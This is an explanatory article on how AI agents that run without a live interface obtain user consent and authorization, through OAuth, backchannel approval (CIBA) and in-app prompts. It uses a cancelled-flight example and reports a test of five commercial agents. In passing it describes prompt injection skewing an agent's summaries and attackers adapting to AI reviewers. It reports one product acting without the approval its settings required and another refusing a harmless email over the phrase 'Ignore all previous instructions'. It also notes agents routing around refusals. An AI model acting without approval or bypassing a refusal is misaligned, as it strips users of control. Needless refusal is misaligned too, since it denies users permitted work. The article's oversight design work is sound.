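# User consent and human oversight for AI agents that act without a direct interface

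## Consent, authorization and oversight when nobody is at the screen

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox or an airline's booking service. Many agents work in a chat window or code editor, where they can ask the user for a decision. Others run in the background or on a server, often while the person they act for is busy or asleep. That person needs some other way to approve, refuse or stop the agent's actions.

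Agents differ from ordinary automation in when decisions are made. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (which publishes widely used login standards), South (2025) defines an agent as a system that acts on decisions the model makes as it runs, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote beforehand. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes this process as a loop. The agent sends the model instructions, descriptions of the available tools and earlier results as context. The model's output selects a tool, the agent calls it, and the result is added to the context for the next round, until the model or the surrounding program ends the run. In the draft's diagram, the user's initial request and the final reply to the user are both optional.

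An agent without an interface (also called a headless or background agent) has no live screen or conversation with its user at the moment it acts. The same assistant can therefore have an interface at noon and none at night. The simplest case is a scheduled job, such as a timer starting the agent at 2 a.m. to sort invoices. A task can also outlive the chat in which it began. South gives the example of an agent that onboards a new employee over days or weeks, ordering hardware, creating an account in the personnel system and enrolling the person in benefits, long after whoever assigned the task has closed the window. An agent can also be called by another agent. A travel-booking agent might hand the hotel search to a specialist agent run by a different company. The specialist then takes its instructions from software, and the traveler may not know that it exists.

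In a small case of the second kind, a user tells an agent on Monday to watch a trip, and connects it to her airline account with permission to read her bookings. At 03:10 on Thursday the airline cancels the flight. A replacement seat costs $420, the airline will hold that fare until 04:00, and the user is asleep. If the agent buys the seat, it spends money she might have preferred to keep, perhaps by taking a later flight or staying home. If it waits, the fare may be gone when she wakes up.

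### Consent, authorization and oversight

Consent is a person's informed agreement to an action, or a class of actions, taken on their behalf. Authorization is the decision, which a system enforces, that a given agent may take a given action. Oversight is a person's practical ability to understand, approve, refuse, stop or correct what an agent does. Each can exist without the others, but they usually occur together when someone sits at a screen and clicks through each step, which is probably why people treat them as one thing.

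Suppose the user is awake and taps "yes, buy it" in the agent's chat window. She has consented, but the airline's server has no record of her tap and the agent's credential only lets it read bookings, so the server rejects the purchase. Kasselman and colleagues state that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not by itself authorization, and that an agent must not treat it as sufficient. Some products have no system to enforce permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) classifies permission systems and includes a category with no known enforcement mechanism, where a user's stated limits hold only as far as the agent complies with them.

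An agent can also easily get authorization without consent. OAuth, the standard framework for granting programs access to accounts, includes the client credentials grant, in which a program identifies itself to a server and receives a credential without any user taking part. The program can use the credential to access another person's data if someone arranged this with the server beforehand. An employer could therefore set up an agent that rebooks staff travel without any traveler seeing a request for consent.

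A user's genuine consent can also outlast the circumstances that justified it. If a user allows purchases on Monday so that an agent can pay for a checked bag, the agent might use the same permission to buy a $420 seat on Thursday. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) calls such consent "residual authority". The study examines eight production agents and reproduces the problem on three agent systems. Tying approvals to more specific actions reduced the exposure but did not eliminate it, because agents still act some time after users consent.

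Oversight can exist on its own. For example, an employee might leave an agent operating a web browser under his own login. South notes that such agents bypass the authorization controls that services build into their programming interfaces, and that a service can hardly tell the agent's clicks from the user's. An IT administrator who notices the session, understands what the agent is doing and shuts it down has fairly full oversight, even though she never consented to anything and no server-side check determined what the agent could do.

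Even if the sleeping traveler had consented to a purchase and the airline had authorized it, she could not intervene at 03:10. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) states that effective oversight requires the causal power to intervene, enough access to information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. This standard is drawn from existing theory and a workshop of thirty experts, and is not an experimental result. It explains why a person nominally "in the loop" provides little oversight if they see only the final output, hours after the tool call that mattered.

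A user can agree to have an agent available without agreeing to let it run unattended, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats these as two separate preferences. Starting a task by hand is enough to show consent to unattended running for that task. Under this proposal, however, long-running jobs that report back by push notification while the user is away should run only if the user has turned them on.

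### The OAuth redirect flow

On the web, OAuth is the usual way to turn a person's consent into authorization. The published standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), was designed to end the practice of giving applications one's password. An application with the password had far more access than it needed, and the user could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. Under OAuth, a printing service can use its own limited credential to fetch someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a proposed successor that was still a draft in October 2026, keeps the same design and removes features that proved insecure.

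There are four roles. The resource owner is the user. The client is the application requesting access, here the agent. The resource server holds the data or service, here the airline's booking system. The authorization server checks who is asking, obtains consent where needed and issues access tokens. An access token is a credential that allows its holder to take specific actions at a service for a set time. A scope is a named permission attached to the token, such as reading bookings.

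When the user connected the agent to her airline account on Monday, she went through the redirect flow, which runs like this:

1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The link carries the client's identifier, the scopes it requests, a return address, and a scrambled version (a hash) of a secret that the client has just generated and keeps to itself.
2. The user logs in on the authorization server's own page, so the client never sees her password.
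3. The server shows a consent screen with the client's request, and the user approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the client's return address with an authorization code in the link. The draft recommends that the code expire within 10 minutes at most, and the client can exchange it for a token only once.
5. The client sends the code and its original secret straight to the authorization server, without the browser. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the value from step 1, which confirms that the client redeeming the code is the one that started the flow.
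6. The server returns an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token, which the client can later trade for new access tokens.
7. The client presents the access token to the resource server, which checks the expiry time and the scope before it answers.

Steps 1 to 4 assume a person at a browser. Hardt and colleagues require the client to be able to start the flow in the user's browser and receive the resulting redirect. Steps 5 to 7 run between machines.

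### The same flow at 03:10

On Thursday morning the agent finds the replacement seat and tries to buy it. Its token covers only reading, so the airline's server can return the error "insufficient_scope", possibly with the name of the scope needed for a purchase. With the redirect flow, getting that scope means going back to step 1.

| Step | What it assumes | What happens at 03:10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
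| 1. Send the browser to the authorization server | The user has a browser open that the client can redirect | The agent can build the link but has nowhere to open it |
| 2. Login | A person can prove who she is | Nobody enters a password or unlocks a device |
| 3. Consent screen | A person reads the request and decides | The server gets neither a yes nor a no |
| 4. Return with a code | The browser comes back and the client is still there to receive it | The server issues no code |
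| 5–7. Exchange and use | Software on both sides | These steps would work, but the agent has no code to exchange |

Step 4 has a further problem if the user finds the link at 07:00 and approves then. The agent's run may have ended hours earlier, and unless the program saved the secret from step 1, it cannot redeem the code. (The fare has gone by then anyway.)

With no user at the screen, the agent could load the login page itself and fill in a stored password, but that restores the password sharing that OAuth was meant to end, and the server's log would show the user approving her own purchase. Kasselman and colleagues bar the language model from accessing the agent's credentials and recommend that users log in by phishing-resistant means such as a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password. The authorization server could also leave out the consent screen. The OAuth 2.1 draft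 lets a server establish approval by means other than asking the user, and mentions skipping the prompt on later authorizations if the server has assurance of the client's identity. The resulting token can be valid even though the user has made no new decision.

OAuth has one good mechanism for when the user is absent, the refresh token. It lets the agent renew its access from Monday to Thursday without a browser or a person, until the user revokes it or the server ends it for another reason, such as a password change or long inactivity. The new tokens cannot include any scope the user did not originally grant, so the agent can keep doing what she approved but gets stuck if the trip requires other permissions.

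According to South, current OAuth works well for agents that act while the user is present and stay within one trust domain (roughly, the systems under a single organization's identity provider), but it may fall short for agents that act later or across organizations. This is a bit too broad about agents that act later, since an agent acting three days later is fine if the scopes it was originally granted cover what it needs. Still, South's account is closer to how OAuth behaves than that of *AI Identity* (2026), which claims that OAuth and related protocols rest on assumptions about humans that autonomous agents inherently violate, so that unmodified OAuth forces an agent either to replay the user's own token or to rely on overly broad, fixed keys. That seems too strong, because an agent with its own client identifier and a refresh token does neither. Both sources agree that approval for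 a new action cannot depend on a live browser session.

### A click and a sentence

On Monday, the user clicked a button next to a named permission on the consent screen and typed a sentence in the chat about watching her trip. South points out that button clicks, forms and menu choices are a "clear, auditable grant of intent", whereas an agent has to interpret free text, and often also documents, images or voice recordings. The agent must work out what the user means and how much authority the user has handed over, and then form a plan, from material that contains no explicit, machine-readable consent signal.

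Her sentence doesn't make clear whether watching a trip includes rebooking it, or whether $420 is a reasonable amount. The answer might depend on whether she is travelling to a funeral or for a weekend away. Her click gave exact permission to read bookings but didn't specify the purpose. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission, and their draft doesn't cover how to translate a mission into permissions. Someone, or something, would have to decide about the $420 as part of that translation.

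South's contrast between a click and a plain-language instruction needs qualifying, because a click is good evidence that a person pressed a button but weaker evidence that she understood the request. South also warns that people who face too many prompts start approving by reflex, and Jenkins and colleagues draw the same lesson from cookie banners. The click is better mostly because it leaves a record. A plain-language instruction can also set off many actions that the user never pictured. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent trying to reserve a table gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get the reservation and moves on to the next, while the first restaurant still has the address.

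### Three routes to consent

If the agent is to buy the seat with the user's consent, that consent can come by one of three routes.

With in-interface approval, the agent asks the user a question in an interface that it or its host application controls, and the user answers there. This requires very little extra infrastructure. At 03:10, though, nobody is reading the chat thread where the question appears. The answer also still has to reach the authorization server in a form it accepts, as the tap on "yes, buy it" showed.

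The approval request can instead go through a separate channel that the agent does not control, such as an authenticator app on the user's phone. In CIBA, a protocol for backchannel approval, the authorization server contacts the user on her own device while the agent waits. This removes the need for a live browser session, but the user must still wake up, read the request and answer within fifty minutes.

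The user can also consent in advance, by stating a goal, a rule or a limit before the agent starts. On Monday she might have told it to rebook her after any cancellation for up to $500. If her phone is on silent, the agent will have her consent before 04:00 only if she gave it in advance. But she will then have agreed to a flight without seeing its price or departure time.

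## Asking in the agent's own interface

Suppose the airline had cancelled the flight at three in the afternoon, with the user at her laptop and the agent's chat window open. The agent could then simply ask her about the $420 seat. A typical in-interface approval runs like this:

1. The model's output proposes a tool call. This is a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a purchase, a flight number and a price of $420. The airline has received nothing yet.
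2. The host application, which is the ordinary program running around the model, intercepts the proposed call.
3. The host looks up the user's setting for that tool, which may allow the call, block it or require her approval.
4. If the setting requires approval, the host displays the call and pauses the run.
5. If she approves, the host sends the call to the airline with the agent's credential. If she refuses, the host sends nothing and adds her refusal to the model's context.
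6. The model continues from there. After a refusal it might give up, ask what she would prefer or propose a different call, which goes back to step 2.

The question in step 4 comes from the host. A tool may also need an answer partway through its own work, such as whether she wants to pay for a checked bag. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to tools, has a mechanism for this called elicitation. In form mode, the server that runs the tool sends the application a message to display and a restricted schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields to fill in. Besozzi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agents Native Authorization via Structured Elicitation*, gives an example where the message asks the user to choose a way of verifying herself. The schema has one required field with two options, an authenticator app or a passkey.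 The application shows the form, the user picks an option, and the reply to the server contains the action "accept" and her choice. (In a second mode, the user gets a link and answers on a web page.)

Elicitation can also collect an approval, for example through a form with a yes-or-no field for buying the seat. But the tool's server only receives a "yes" from the host application and can't verify that a person gave it.

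### What this requires of the agent

The host needs a live session or a way to keep the paused run until the user answers. If the host's process ends before then, the proposed call is lost unless the host saved it and its context. Even a saved call can become outdated. An approval at 07:00 comes too late for the $420 fare, so the purchase fails. If the call's arguments specified "cheapest available seat" but no price, the purchase might succeed at a price the user never saw.

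The prompt must also accurately show what the agent will do, so the host should build it from the call's actual arguments and then run exactly that call. If the prompt contains only the model's summary, the user approves the call without seeing those arguments. "Rebook the cancelled flight" accurately describes both a $420 purchase and a $1,400 one. The summary may also be misleading because of prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in a web page or email and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. The planted text can lead the model to describe a harmful call in reassuring terms.

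Finally, something other than the model has to hold the call back. Telling the model to ask before buying anything isn't enough, because a model that misreads the situation or has read a malicious email may not follow the instruction. In a June message to an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mailing list, Bu (2026) proposed treating the part of an agent that faces the model as untrusted. Credentials and signing keys would sit behind a separate component, which would receive narrow requests from the model's side and could reject them independently. A bad call proposed by the model would then take effect only if that component accepted it.

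In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions. They found that 12 enforce those permissions deterministically, either through ordinary code or by asking the user to decide. None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

### Five commercial agents

Commercial products are further from this ideal. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, setting each one up in a clean environment with a new account. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account made for the experiment and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They then asked each agent to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks in a fresh session under each permission setting, and finally withdrew the permission to see whether the agent would fail.

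| Product | Did it ask the user? | Automatic reviewer | What the user could not do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Yes, for every action under a permission | No option to use one | Turn the prompts off or approve in advance |
| Claude chatbot | Usually, under "Needs approval" | Yes, without notice | Turn the reviewer off and keep the tool |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Yes, for example before deleting files | None reported | Withdraw a file permission from an old session |
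| Codex (desktop) | Yes, by default | Optional, off by default | Choose the reviewer for some tools only |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No | None reported | Set any permission for the remote browser |

An automatic reviewer is a language model that decides, in place of the user, whether a proposed tool call may go ahead. Codex, which has the clearest version, provides a visible switch to turn the reviewer on and leaves it off by default. The switch covers every tool in the session, so a user can't have the reviewer handle file reads while she decides about deletions herself.

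The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the call with a tag marking it as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of how closed software works, but the log entry is stronger evidence. The inference was probably right in this case, since the researchers had asked for an email and an unsent draft does little harm. But the setting was labeled as requiring approval, and the user had no way to know when the product would act without it.

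In OpenAI's ChatGPT, chat mode needed permission to open Gmail, but agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser, could open the same mailbox without it. The researchers found no setting to approve or deny anything the browser did. Agent mode gave users the least control of the five products, and it is arguably the most like an agent without an interface, since the work happens on another machine.

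ChatGPT also had AI checks that made permissions stricter. When the researchers asked it to send a harmless email that imitated a prompt injection ("Ignore all previous instructions"), it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. Wrongly refusing is safer than approving an action without telling the user, but here too the software overrode what the user had asked for. Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent prompts can make users appear to have control that they don't have.

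The walkthrough covers two companies over a few weeks, and the products change quickly. Michael and Roesner had no access to the source code, so they can't tell how often Claude's reviewer steps in. They also had no outside participants, so their results show what the products allow but not how carefully ordinary users read the prompts.

### Is the user's click enough?

Even when the agent's prompt works perfectly, the user's tap on it doesn't authorize the purchase. Kasselman and colleagues rule out relying on local confirmation alone and require the user's confirmation to be bound to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. After the tap, the agent should therefore start an OAuth authorization step, such as a backchannel approval, before it accesses a protected resource. If the server decides that a request needs the user's explicit confirmation, it should obtain that confirmation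 or decline the request.

The draft's stated reason is that the final decision remains with the authorization server. Bu quotes a fuller reason from Yaron Sheffer's review of the June text. In ordinary two-factor login, the second device protects an account from an outside attacker, but with agents, Sheffer points out, the main concern is that the agent itself will act outside its authorized scope. If so, a confirmation that only the agent can report is poor evidence, because it comes from the software whose conduct is in doubt. A buggy or compromised host could report a tap that never happened, and the airline couldn't tell it from a real one.

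Sheffer also criticized the section on human approval as too narrow. It relied on a push notification to a separate device, although the agent may already be running on the user's phone. It also didn't discuss user consent separately from OAuth delegation, and the July version still doesn't. Kasselman and colleagues admit that backchannel approval isn't well suited to the confirmations an agent needs in the middle of a task. So the rule forbids relying on the click, but its main alternative is unfinished.

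#### Actions that no authorization server governs

The rule works less well for a desktop agent that wants to overwrite a spreadsheet on the user's own laptop. The operating system generally lets the host application write wherever the user could, and no authorization server or other outside party has to approve the change. If local confirmation were never sufficient, the agent could never save the spreadsheet, even if the user approved.

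Kasselman and colleagues probably don't intend this, since their instruction to convert the tap into an OAuth event applies to "protected resources". So for the local file, the user's click has to serve as both consent and authorization, provided the host's code actually holds the call back. The operating system can add protection by confining the application to one folder, so that a host that ignores a refusal still can't write elsewhere. The operating system played a similar role in the walkthrough. Once Claude Cowork had permission to delete files in a folder, an older session kept that permission when the user reopened it, despite a warning that suggested otherwise. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, the user could remove the permission permanently only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

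Some commands run locally but have effects elsewhere. For example, a desktop agent might propose a command that publishes a folder to the user's website. The host shows a local prompt. The command then uses a credential that has been on the laptop for weeks, and the hosting company's server accepts it, so the user's click is the only new decision. Kasselman and colleagues require the confirmation to be bound to a grant, but they don't make clear whether a valid token from weeks ago is enough or whether each confirmation needs a fresh one. Requiring a fresh token would protect the website better, but it would also mean asking the user about the same command twice, once in the local prompt and once to authorize the new token.

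If the host enforces a user's refusal, it works without the server's cooperation because the call never leaves the machine. Approval can't permit anything beyond what the agent's token already allows. Asking in the agent's own interface is therefore a good way to limit authority that the agent got elsewhere, and it may be the only limit on what the agent does on the user's own machine.

#### Where the rule stands

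The rule is not currently binding. It comes from version 03 of the draft (July 2026), which is labeled informational. Sheffer noted in June that mandatory wording is unusual in such a document and could be confusing. At a July meeting, WIMSE, the working group on identity for software services, discussed whether to adopt the draft. According to the IETF minutes, several participants were in favor, while one objected that the draft conflates its definitions.

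The group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced it. The status page for the old draft was last updated on September 9, 2026. Adoption means the group has accepted the text as a starting point, but the group can still change or drop the rule before anything becomes a standard.

### Showing the challenge and obtaining a token

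Besozzi proposes a middle way, called Agent Native Authorization. The user answers in the agent's interface, but the authorization server sets the questions and checks the answers, and the purchase can't go ahead without a token from that server. The design extends OAuth 2.0 First-Party Applications, another IETF draft, which defines how an application and an authorization server exchange these questions and answers. Besozzi's design puts the questions in the format of MCP's form-mode elicitation, so an agent's host can display them without custom code.

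For the $420 seat, with the user at her laptop, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the booking tool, and the server that runs the tool sends an authorization request to the airline's authorization server.
2. The authorization server answers with the error "insufficient_authorization", a session identifier and a description of the first challenge.
3. The tool's server forwards the challenge to the agent's host, which shows it as a form. The user chooses between her authenticator app and a passkey.
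4. Her choice goes back along the same path with the session identifier. If she chose the app, the authorization server sends a second form for the app's six-digit code.
5. She types the code. If it is correct, the authorization server issues an authorization code, which the tool's server exchanges for an access token.
6. The tool's server can now make the purchase.

This fixes the main weakness of the tap, because a host can't invent a valid six-digit code as it can a "yes". The model also no longer decides when to ask. Besozzi reasons that agents don't inherently distinguish routine operations from sensitive ones, so in the draft the authorization server issues a challenge when the agent attempts something sensitive.

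Besozzi describes the token as cryptographic proof that a human satisfied the required challenge at a specific time, but it doesn't prove that the user agreed to spend $420. The messages in the draft's examples contain a notice that additional verification is required and a request for her code, but not what she is approving. The authorization server could include the flight and the price, since the message is free text. But the host displays that message and passes on the code, so a compromised host could tell her that the code is for viewing her bookings and then use it to buy the seat. The draft's security considerations section contains only "TBD".

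The draft also favors agents that belong to the service they act on. Besozzi calls an agent first-party if a single operator controls its client software, the tool's server and the authorization server, as with an airline's own assistant. Only a first-party agent can handle a passkey inside its own interface. With a third-party agent, such as the traveler's, the user has to follow a link to a browser to use a passkey. The six-digit code would work with either kind of agent, but it is the option that shows the host an answer it could reuse until the code expires.

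Besozzi submitted the draft on April 3, 2026, without a working group's backing, and version 00 expired on October 5. It's best read as a worked-out idea. By its own terms, it applies only while a human is interacting with the agent, so it wouldn't have helped at 03:10.

### Approval fatigue

Everything so far assumes that the user reads the prompt, which becomes less likely as prompts multiply. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them when there are too many. A hypothetical user with 12 agents that each make 50 requests a day would get 600 prompts a day. At 10 seconds each, they would take her 100 minutes. She could get through them in 20 minutes by spending two seconds on each, but that is hardly enough time to read a flight number and a price, and a serious mistake would appear in the same kind of box as any other request.

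Michael and Roesner consider the risk high for commercial agents because these agents rely so much on prompts. They cite research on privacy fatigue and security warnings, which found that overwhelmed users ignore warnings and grant more permissions than they should. Those studies date from 2014 to 2019 and concern ordinary software, so the argument applies to agents by analogy. The analogy is fairly safe because the effect doesn't depend on who wrote the request. But we can't estimate from it how many prompts a day are too many, or how many bad requests people approve.

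There are several ways to reduce the number of prompts, and each has a drawback. One is for the host to remember an answer and apply it to later requests. Two research systems in the survey, IsolateGPT and GAAP, do this by treating the user's decision as a change to the policy, which ordinary code then enforces. This saves many clicks, but an answer about one purchase may be wrong for the next. Two other systems learn from the user's choices without letting her prevent or undo this learning, and Michael and Roesner object that a single decision may not hold in all future circumstances.

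The host can instead check each call against a policy and contact the user only when it detects a violation. Michael and Roesner distinguish this from designs in which the user judges every call herself. Policy checks produce far fewer prompts if the policy is good, but the user won't hear about violations they miss.

A language model can review the agent's requests instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that does this, which users can turn on and off, and another mode that skips permission checks with no reviewer. An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired after hundreds of requests, but it can give different answers to the same request. Michael and Roesner also point to research in which attackers got past AI-based safeguards by adapting to them. Text that misleads the agent's model might also mislead the reviewer if the reviewer reads it. For now, users of commercial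 agents often have to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

Users may turn on automatic approval out of fatigue, or because they have learned which steps their agent gets right. The second group may now monitor the run as a whole and interrupt when something looks wrong, which is how people usually supervise a competent assistant. Counting approvals won't separate these users from those who have given up, since both let nearly everything through. Interruptions would be more informative. If users interrupt less as automatic approval increases, fatigue or misplaced trust is the likelier explanation. They are probably monitoring if they interrupt at least as often as before, and mostly at steps that really were mistakes.

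Monitoring suits work that the user can reverse, such as edits to a document under version control. It is much weaker for a purchase or a sent email, which may be final by the time she notices it. Monitoring also depends on her presence even more than approval does. A pending prompt holds the call until she comes back, although she loses the fare. If automatic approval is on and nobody is watching, the agent buys the seat at 03:10 and she finds out in the morning.

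## Asking through a separate channel

With backchannel approval, the airline's authorization server can reach the user on her phone, which is probably beside her bed at 03:10. She answers the server directly, so the agent can't make up her answer, which it could do if she were tapping a button in its own interface. If she approves, the server issues a token that the airline accepts.

The protocol for this, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), is older than today's AI agents. *OpenID Connect MODRNA Client initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow 1.0* (Fernandez, Walter and Nennker, 2017) described an early version, and *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) set out the final one. Its examples are a call center checking a caller's identity, a bank teller checking a customer's, and a shopper using a phone to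 approve a payment at a shop's terminal. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts CIBA to financial services and adds the example of a fuel station. In all these cases the user expects the request, because she has just phoned or is standing at the till. A traveler asleep at home doesn't expect one, and some of CIBA's safeguards work less well for her.

RFC 9126 is the IETF standard for pushed authorization requests, though some vendor pages mistakenly use the number for CIBA. In a pushed authorization request, the client sends the details of its request directly to the server but still has to redirect the user's browser afterwards.

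### From request to token

A CIBA exchange runs like this:

1. The agent sends a request to a dedicated address at the authorization server, the backchannel authentication endpoint, and proves its own identity with credentials it has registered there.
2. The server checks the request, works out which user it concerns and immediately returns an identifier, the "auth_req_id".
3. The server chooses a way to reach the user's device. She logs in there and approves or refuses.
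4. The agent learns the outcome, either by asking the server repeatedly or by receiving a message from it.
5. If she approved, the server issues an access token, an ID token (a signed statement of who the user is) and sometimes a refresh token.

The request in step 1 has these main fields:

| Field | Rule | In the flight request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| scope | Required, and must include "openid" | "openid" plus the airline's permission for purchases |
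| login_hint, login_hint_token or id_token_hint | Exactly one of the three | The ID token from Monday's login, if the agent obtained one |
| requested_expiry | Optional | 3,000 seconds |
| binding_message | Optional | A short text for the user's phone |
| user_code | Optional | Left out |
| client_notification_token | Required if the server is to call the agent back | Left out, since this agent polls |

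The hint identifies the person the server should contact. It can be a phone number or email address, but Fernandez and colleagues point out the privacy risk of using such identifiers and suggest an ID token as one alternative. ID tokens usually expire quickly, but servers should accept expired ones as hints for a reasonable period, so a token issued on Monday may still work as a hint on Thursday.

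The server's reply contains the identifier, its lifetime in seconds and, optionally, the minimum number of seconds between polls, which defaults to 5. The server may ignore the expiry that the agent requested, so the agent has to plan by the lifetime in the reply, which is only 120 seconds in the specification's example.

### Poll, ping and push

The agent can get the result in three ways. It picks one when it registers with the server, and the server may deliver the result only in that way.

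| Mode | How the result arrives | What the agent must host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poll | The agent asks the server's token endpoint at intervals | Nothing |
| Ping | The server sends the identifier to the agent, which then fetches the tokens | An HTTPS address that the server can call |
| Push | The server sends the tokens themselves | An HTTPS address, plus checks that nobody has altered the tokens |

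Polling suits an agent on a laptop because outside servers usually can't call it. Polling takes many requests, but a server can reduce the number by holding each one open until there is something to report, for up to 30 seconds.

For an agent on a server, ping is probably the best choice because the agent's process can end and the callback can start a new one when the user has answered. The agent still has to authenticate itself to collect the tokens, so someone who steals the callback gets only an identifier. If the callback gets lost, the agent can poll instead.

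Push lacks that fallback, because a push client isn't allowed to use the token endpoint for CIBA. The server also sends the tokens to whatever address is on file, and Fernandez and colleagues warn that it should make sure the client controls that address.

The agent needs its own timer to detect that the user hasn't responded, because neither callback mode guarantees a notice when a request expires. In ping mode, the server doesn't have to send a ping on expiry, and in push mode, the expiry message is optional.

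### Pending, slow down, expired, denied

Until the user approves, a polling agent gets one of four answers:

| Answer | Meaning | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| authorization_pending | The user hasn't answered yet | Wait out the interval and ask again |
| slow_down | Still pending, but the agent must poll less often | Add at least 5 seconds to the interval for this and all later polls |
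| expired_token | The identifier has run out | Stop polling, and send a new request only if the action is still possible and worth another prompt |
| access_denied | The user refused | Stop, record the refusal and don't ask again automatically |

The advice in the last row isn't in the specification, which defines the refusal but doesn't tell the client how to behave afterwards.

The agent can also lose a request if it keeps polling faster than the interval allows. The server may return "invalid_request", after which the agent must stop using that identifier. The user could then approve the purchase on her phone without the agent ever getting the token.

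The server can also return "access_denied" in reply to the first message, before it has contacted anyone. The refusal then comes from a policy, such as one that bars this kind of client from making purchases, so an agent would be wrong to tell the user that she declined the seat.

### Fifty minutes for a $420 seat

The agent sends its request at 03:10 with an expiry of 3,000 seconds, the time left until the airline releases the fare at 04:00. If the server accepts that expiry and gives no polling interval, the agent can poll every 5 seconds, or about 600 times in total. A "slow_down" response near the start would raise the interval to 10 seconds and halve that number.

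**She approves.** The phone wakes her at 03:31, after the agent has polled about 250 times. She unlocks it, logs in with a fingerprint and approves the purchase. The agent's next poll, a few seconds later, returns an access token that covers it. The agent checks that the seat still costs $420, buys it and leaves her a confirmation.

An approval at 03:59:58 would be less useful, because the agent might collect the token just as the airline releases the fare. Requesting 2,880 seconds would be better, because it leaves two minutes for the purchase.

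**If she refuses,** the next poll returns "access_denied" and no token. The response includes no reason, so the agent can't determine whether she objected to the price or the flight. It can use its existing permission to read her bookings and prepare options for the morning, but it shouldn't send a second prompt at 03:32 offering a $390 seat.

**She doesn't answer** because her phone is on silent. At 04:00 the request expires and the agent still has no token, so it can't buy the seat from the airline. It records what happened, and she reads the record at 07:00. She has missed the fare, but treating silence as consent would make the request pointless.

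The airline's server enforces this outcome only for purchases from the airline. If the agent also has a stored card number for a travel reseller, it could buy the same seat there, whether or not she had answered. In the OpenID Foundation (2026) announcement of its new approval drafts, a vice president at Okta, a company that sells login software, claims that agents already work around policy limits in increasingly complex ways. The remark supports a vendor's product area and has no data behind it, but the risk is plausible. The host application has to block other routes to the purchase while the request is open and after a refusal.

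Doing nothing is also a poor default if the agent has already done part of the job. Suppose it cancelled her old hotel at 03:09 to match the new flight. If she doesn't reply, she has neither a flight nor a room. The agent should ask before the first step that it can't undo.

### What the agent and the user need

To use CIBA, an agent needs its own credentials. It sends them with the original request and again when it asks for tokens. Fernandez and colleagues recommend public-key cryptography over a shared secret. The agent also needs one of the three hints to identify the user.

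It also needs to save, at a minimum, the identifier, its expiry time, the current polling interval, and the proposed purchase, including the flight and price. If the process crashes at 03:20 without saving these, no program can redeem an approval given at 03:31. Worse, a restarted agent may notice the cancelled flight again and send a second prompt for the same seat.

While it waits, the agent can do other work, but it should keep checking whether its request still makes sense. For example, the airline might reinstate the original flight at 03:25. CIBA has no message for withdrawing a request, so the prompt stays on the phone until it expires. An agent that polls for the token can stop polling so that it never collects one, even if the user approves, but an agent that uses push mode will still receive the token and must discard it.

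The user must enroll a device beforehand. According to Auth0's *user authentication with ciba*, push notifications require an enrolled phone but no open browser session or earlier login. She enrolls with the airline's login system rather than with the agent. If her agent deals with ten services, she may have to enroll with all ten, and each must support CIBA. If a service doesn't, the agent needs another way to reach her, such as a server that represents her.

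### A commercial version

Auth0, a login service that companies build into their own applications, offers CIBA specifically for AI agents. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes a use case much like the flight, in which an agent arranging a business trip finds a flight and a hotel but needs the user's final approval to pay for them. The agent's backend can attach structured transaction details to its request so that the phone can show a payee and an amount. The backend then polls for the result.

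Auth0 prefers a push notification through its Guardian app. The other option is an email with a link that opens in a browser. Companies have to turn this on explicitly, and Auth0 warns that email is more vulnerable to phishing. (The description of the flow also mentions text messages, but the list of available channels doesn't.)

Auth0 chooses the channel based on the expiry time the agent requests. If the company has enabled both push notifications and email, Auth0 sends a push notification for expiry times of up to 300 seconds and an email for those from 301 seconds to 72 hours.

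If the airline used Auth0, the agent's 3,000-second request would go out as an email, which is unlikely to wake the traveler. A push notification might wake her, but it would expire at 03:15, and covering the whole fifty minutes that way would take ten requests in a row. The agent could disturb her less by sending one push notification at 03:10 and, if she doesn't answer, one email at 03:15 that is valid for the remaining 2,700 seconds. She would get at most two prompts, but she would have to wake up for the first or happen to check her email before 04:00.

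CIBA allows a request that notifies the user once and stays open for fifty minutes, but a company using this product can't offer it in its standard form. The limit is probably sensible for ordinary logins, where a prompt left unanswered for five minutes is suspicious.

### Unwanted prompts

Ten prompts in fifty minutes would irritate a user if her own agent sent them, but they would be dangerous if someone else did. An attacker who knows her phone number or email address may be able to start requests in her name, either with a malicious client or by entering her details into a legitimate one. If she is half asleep, she might approve a request just to stop the notifications.

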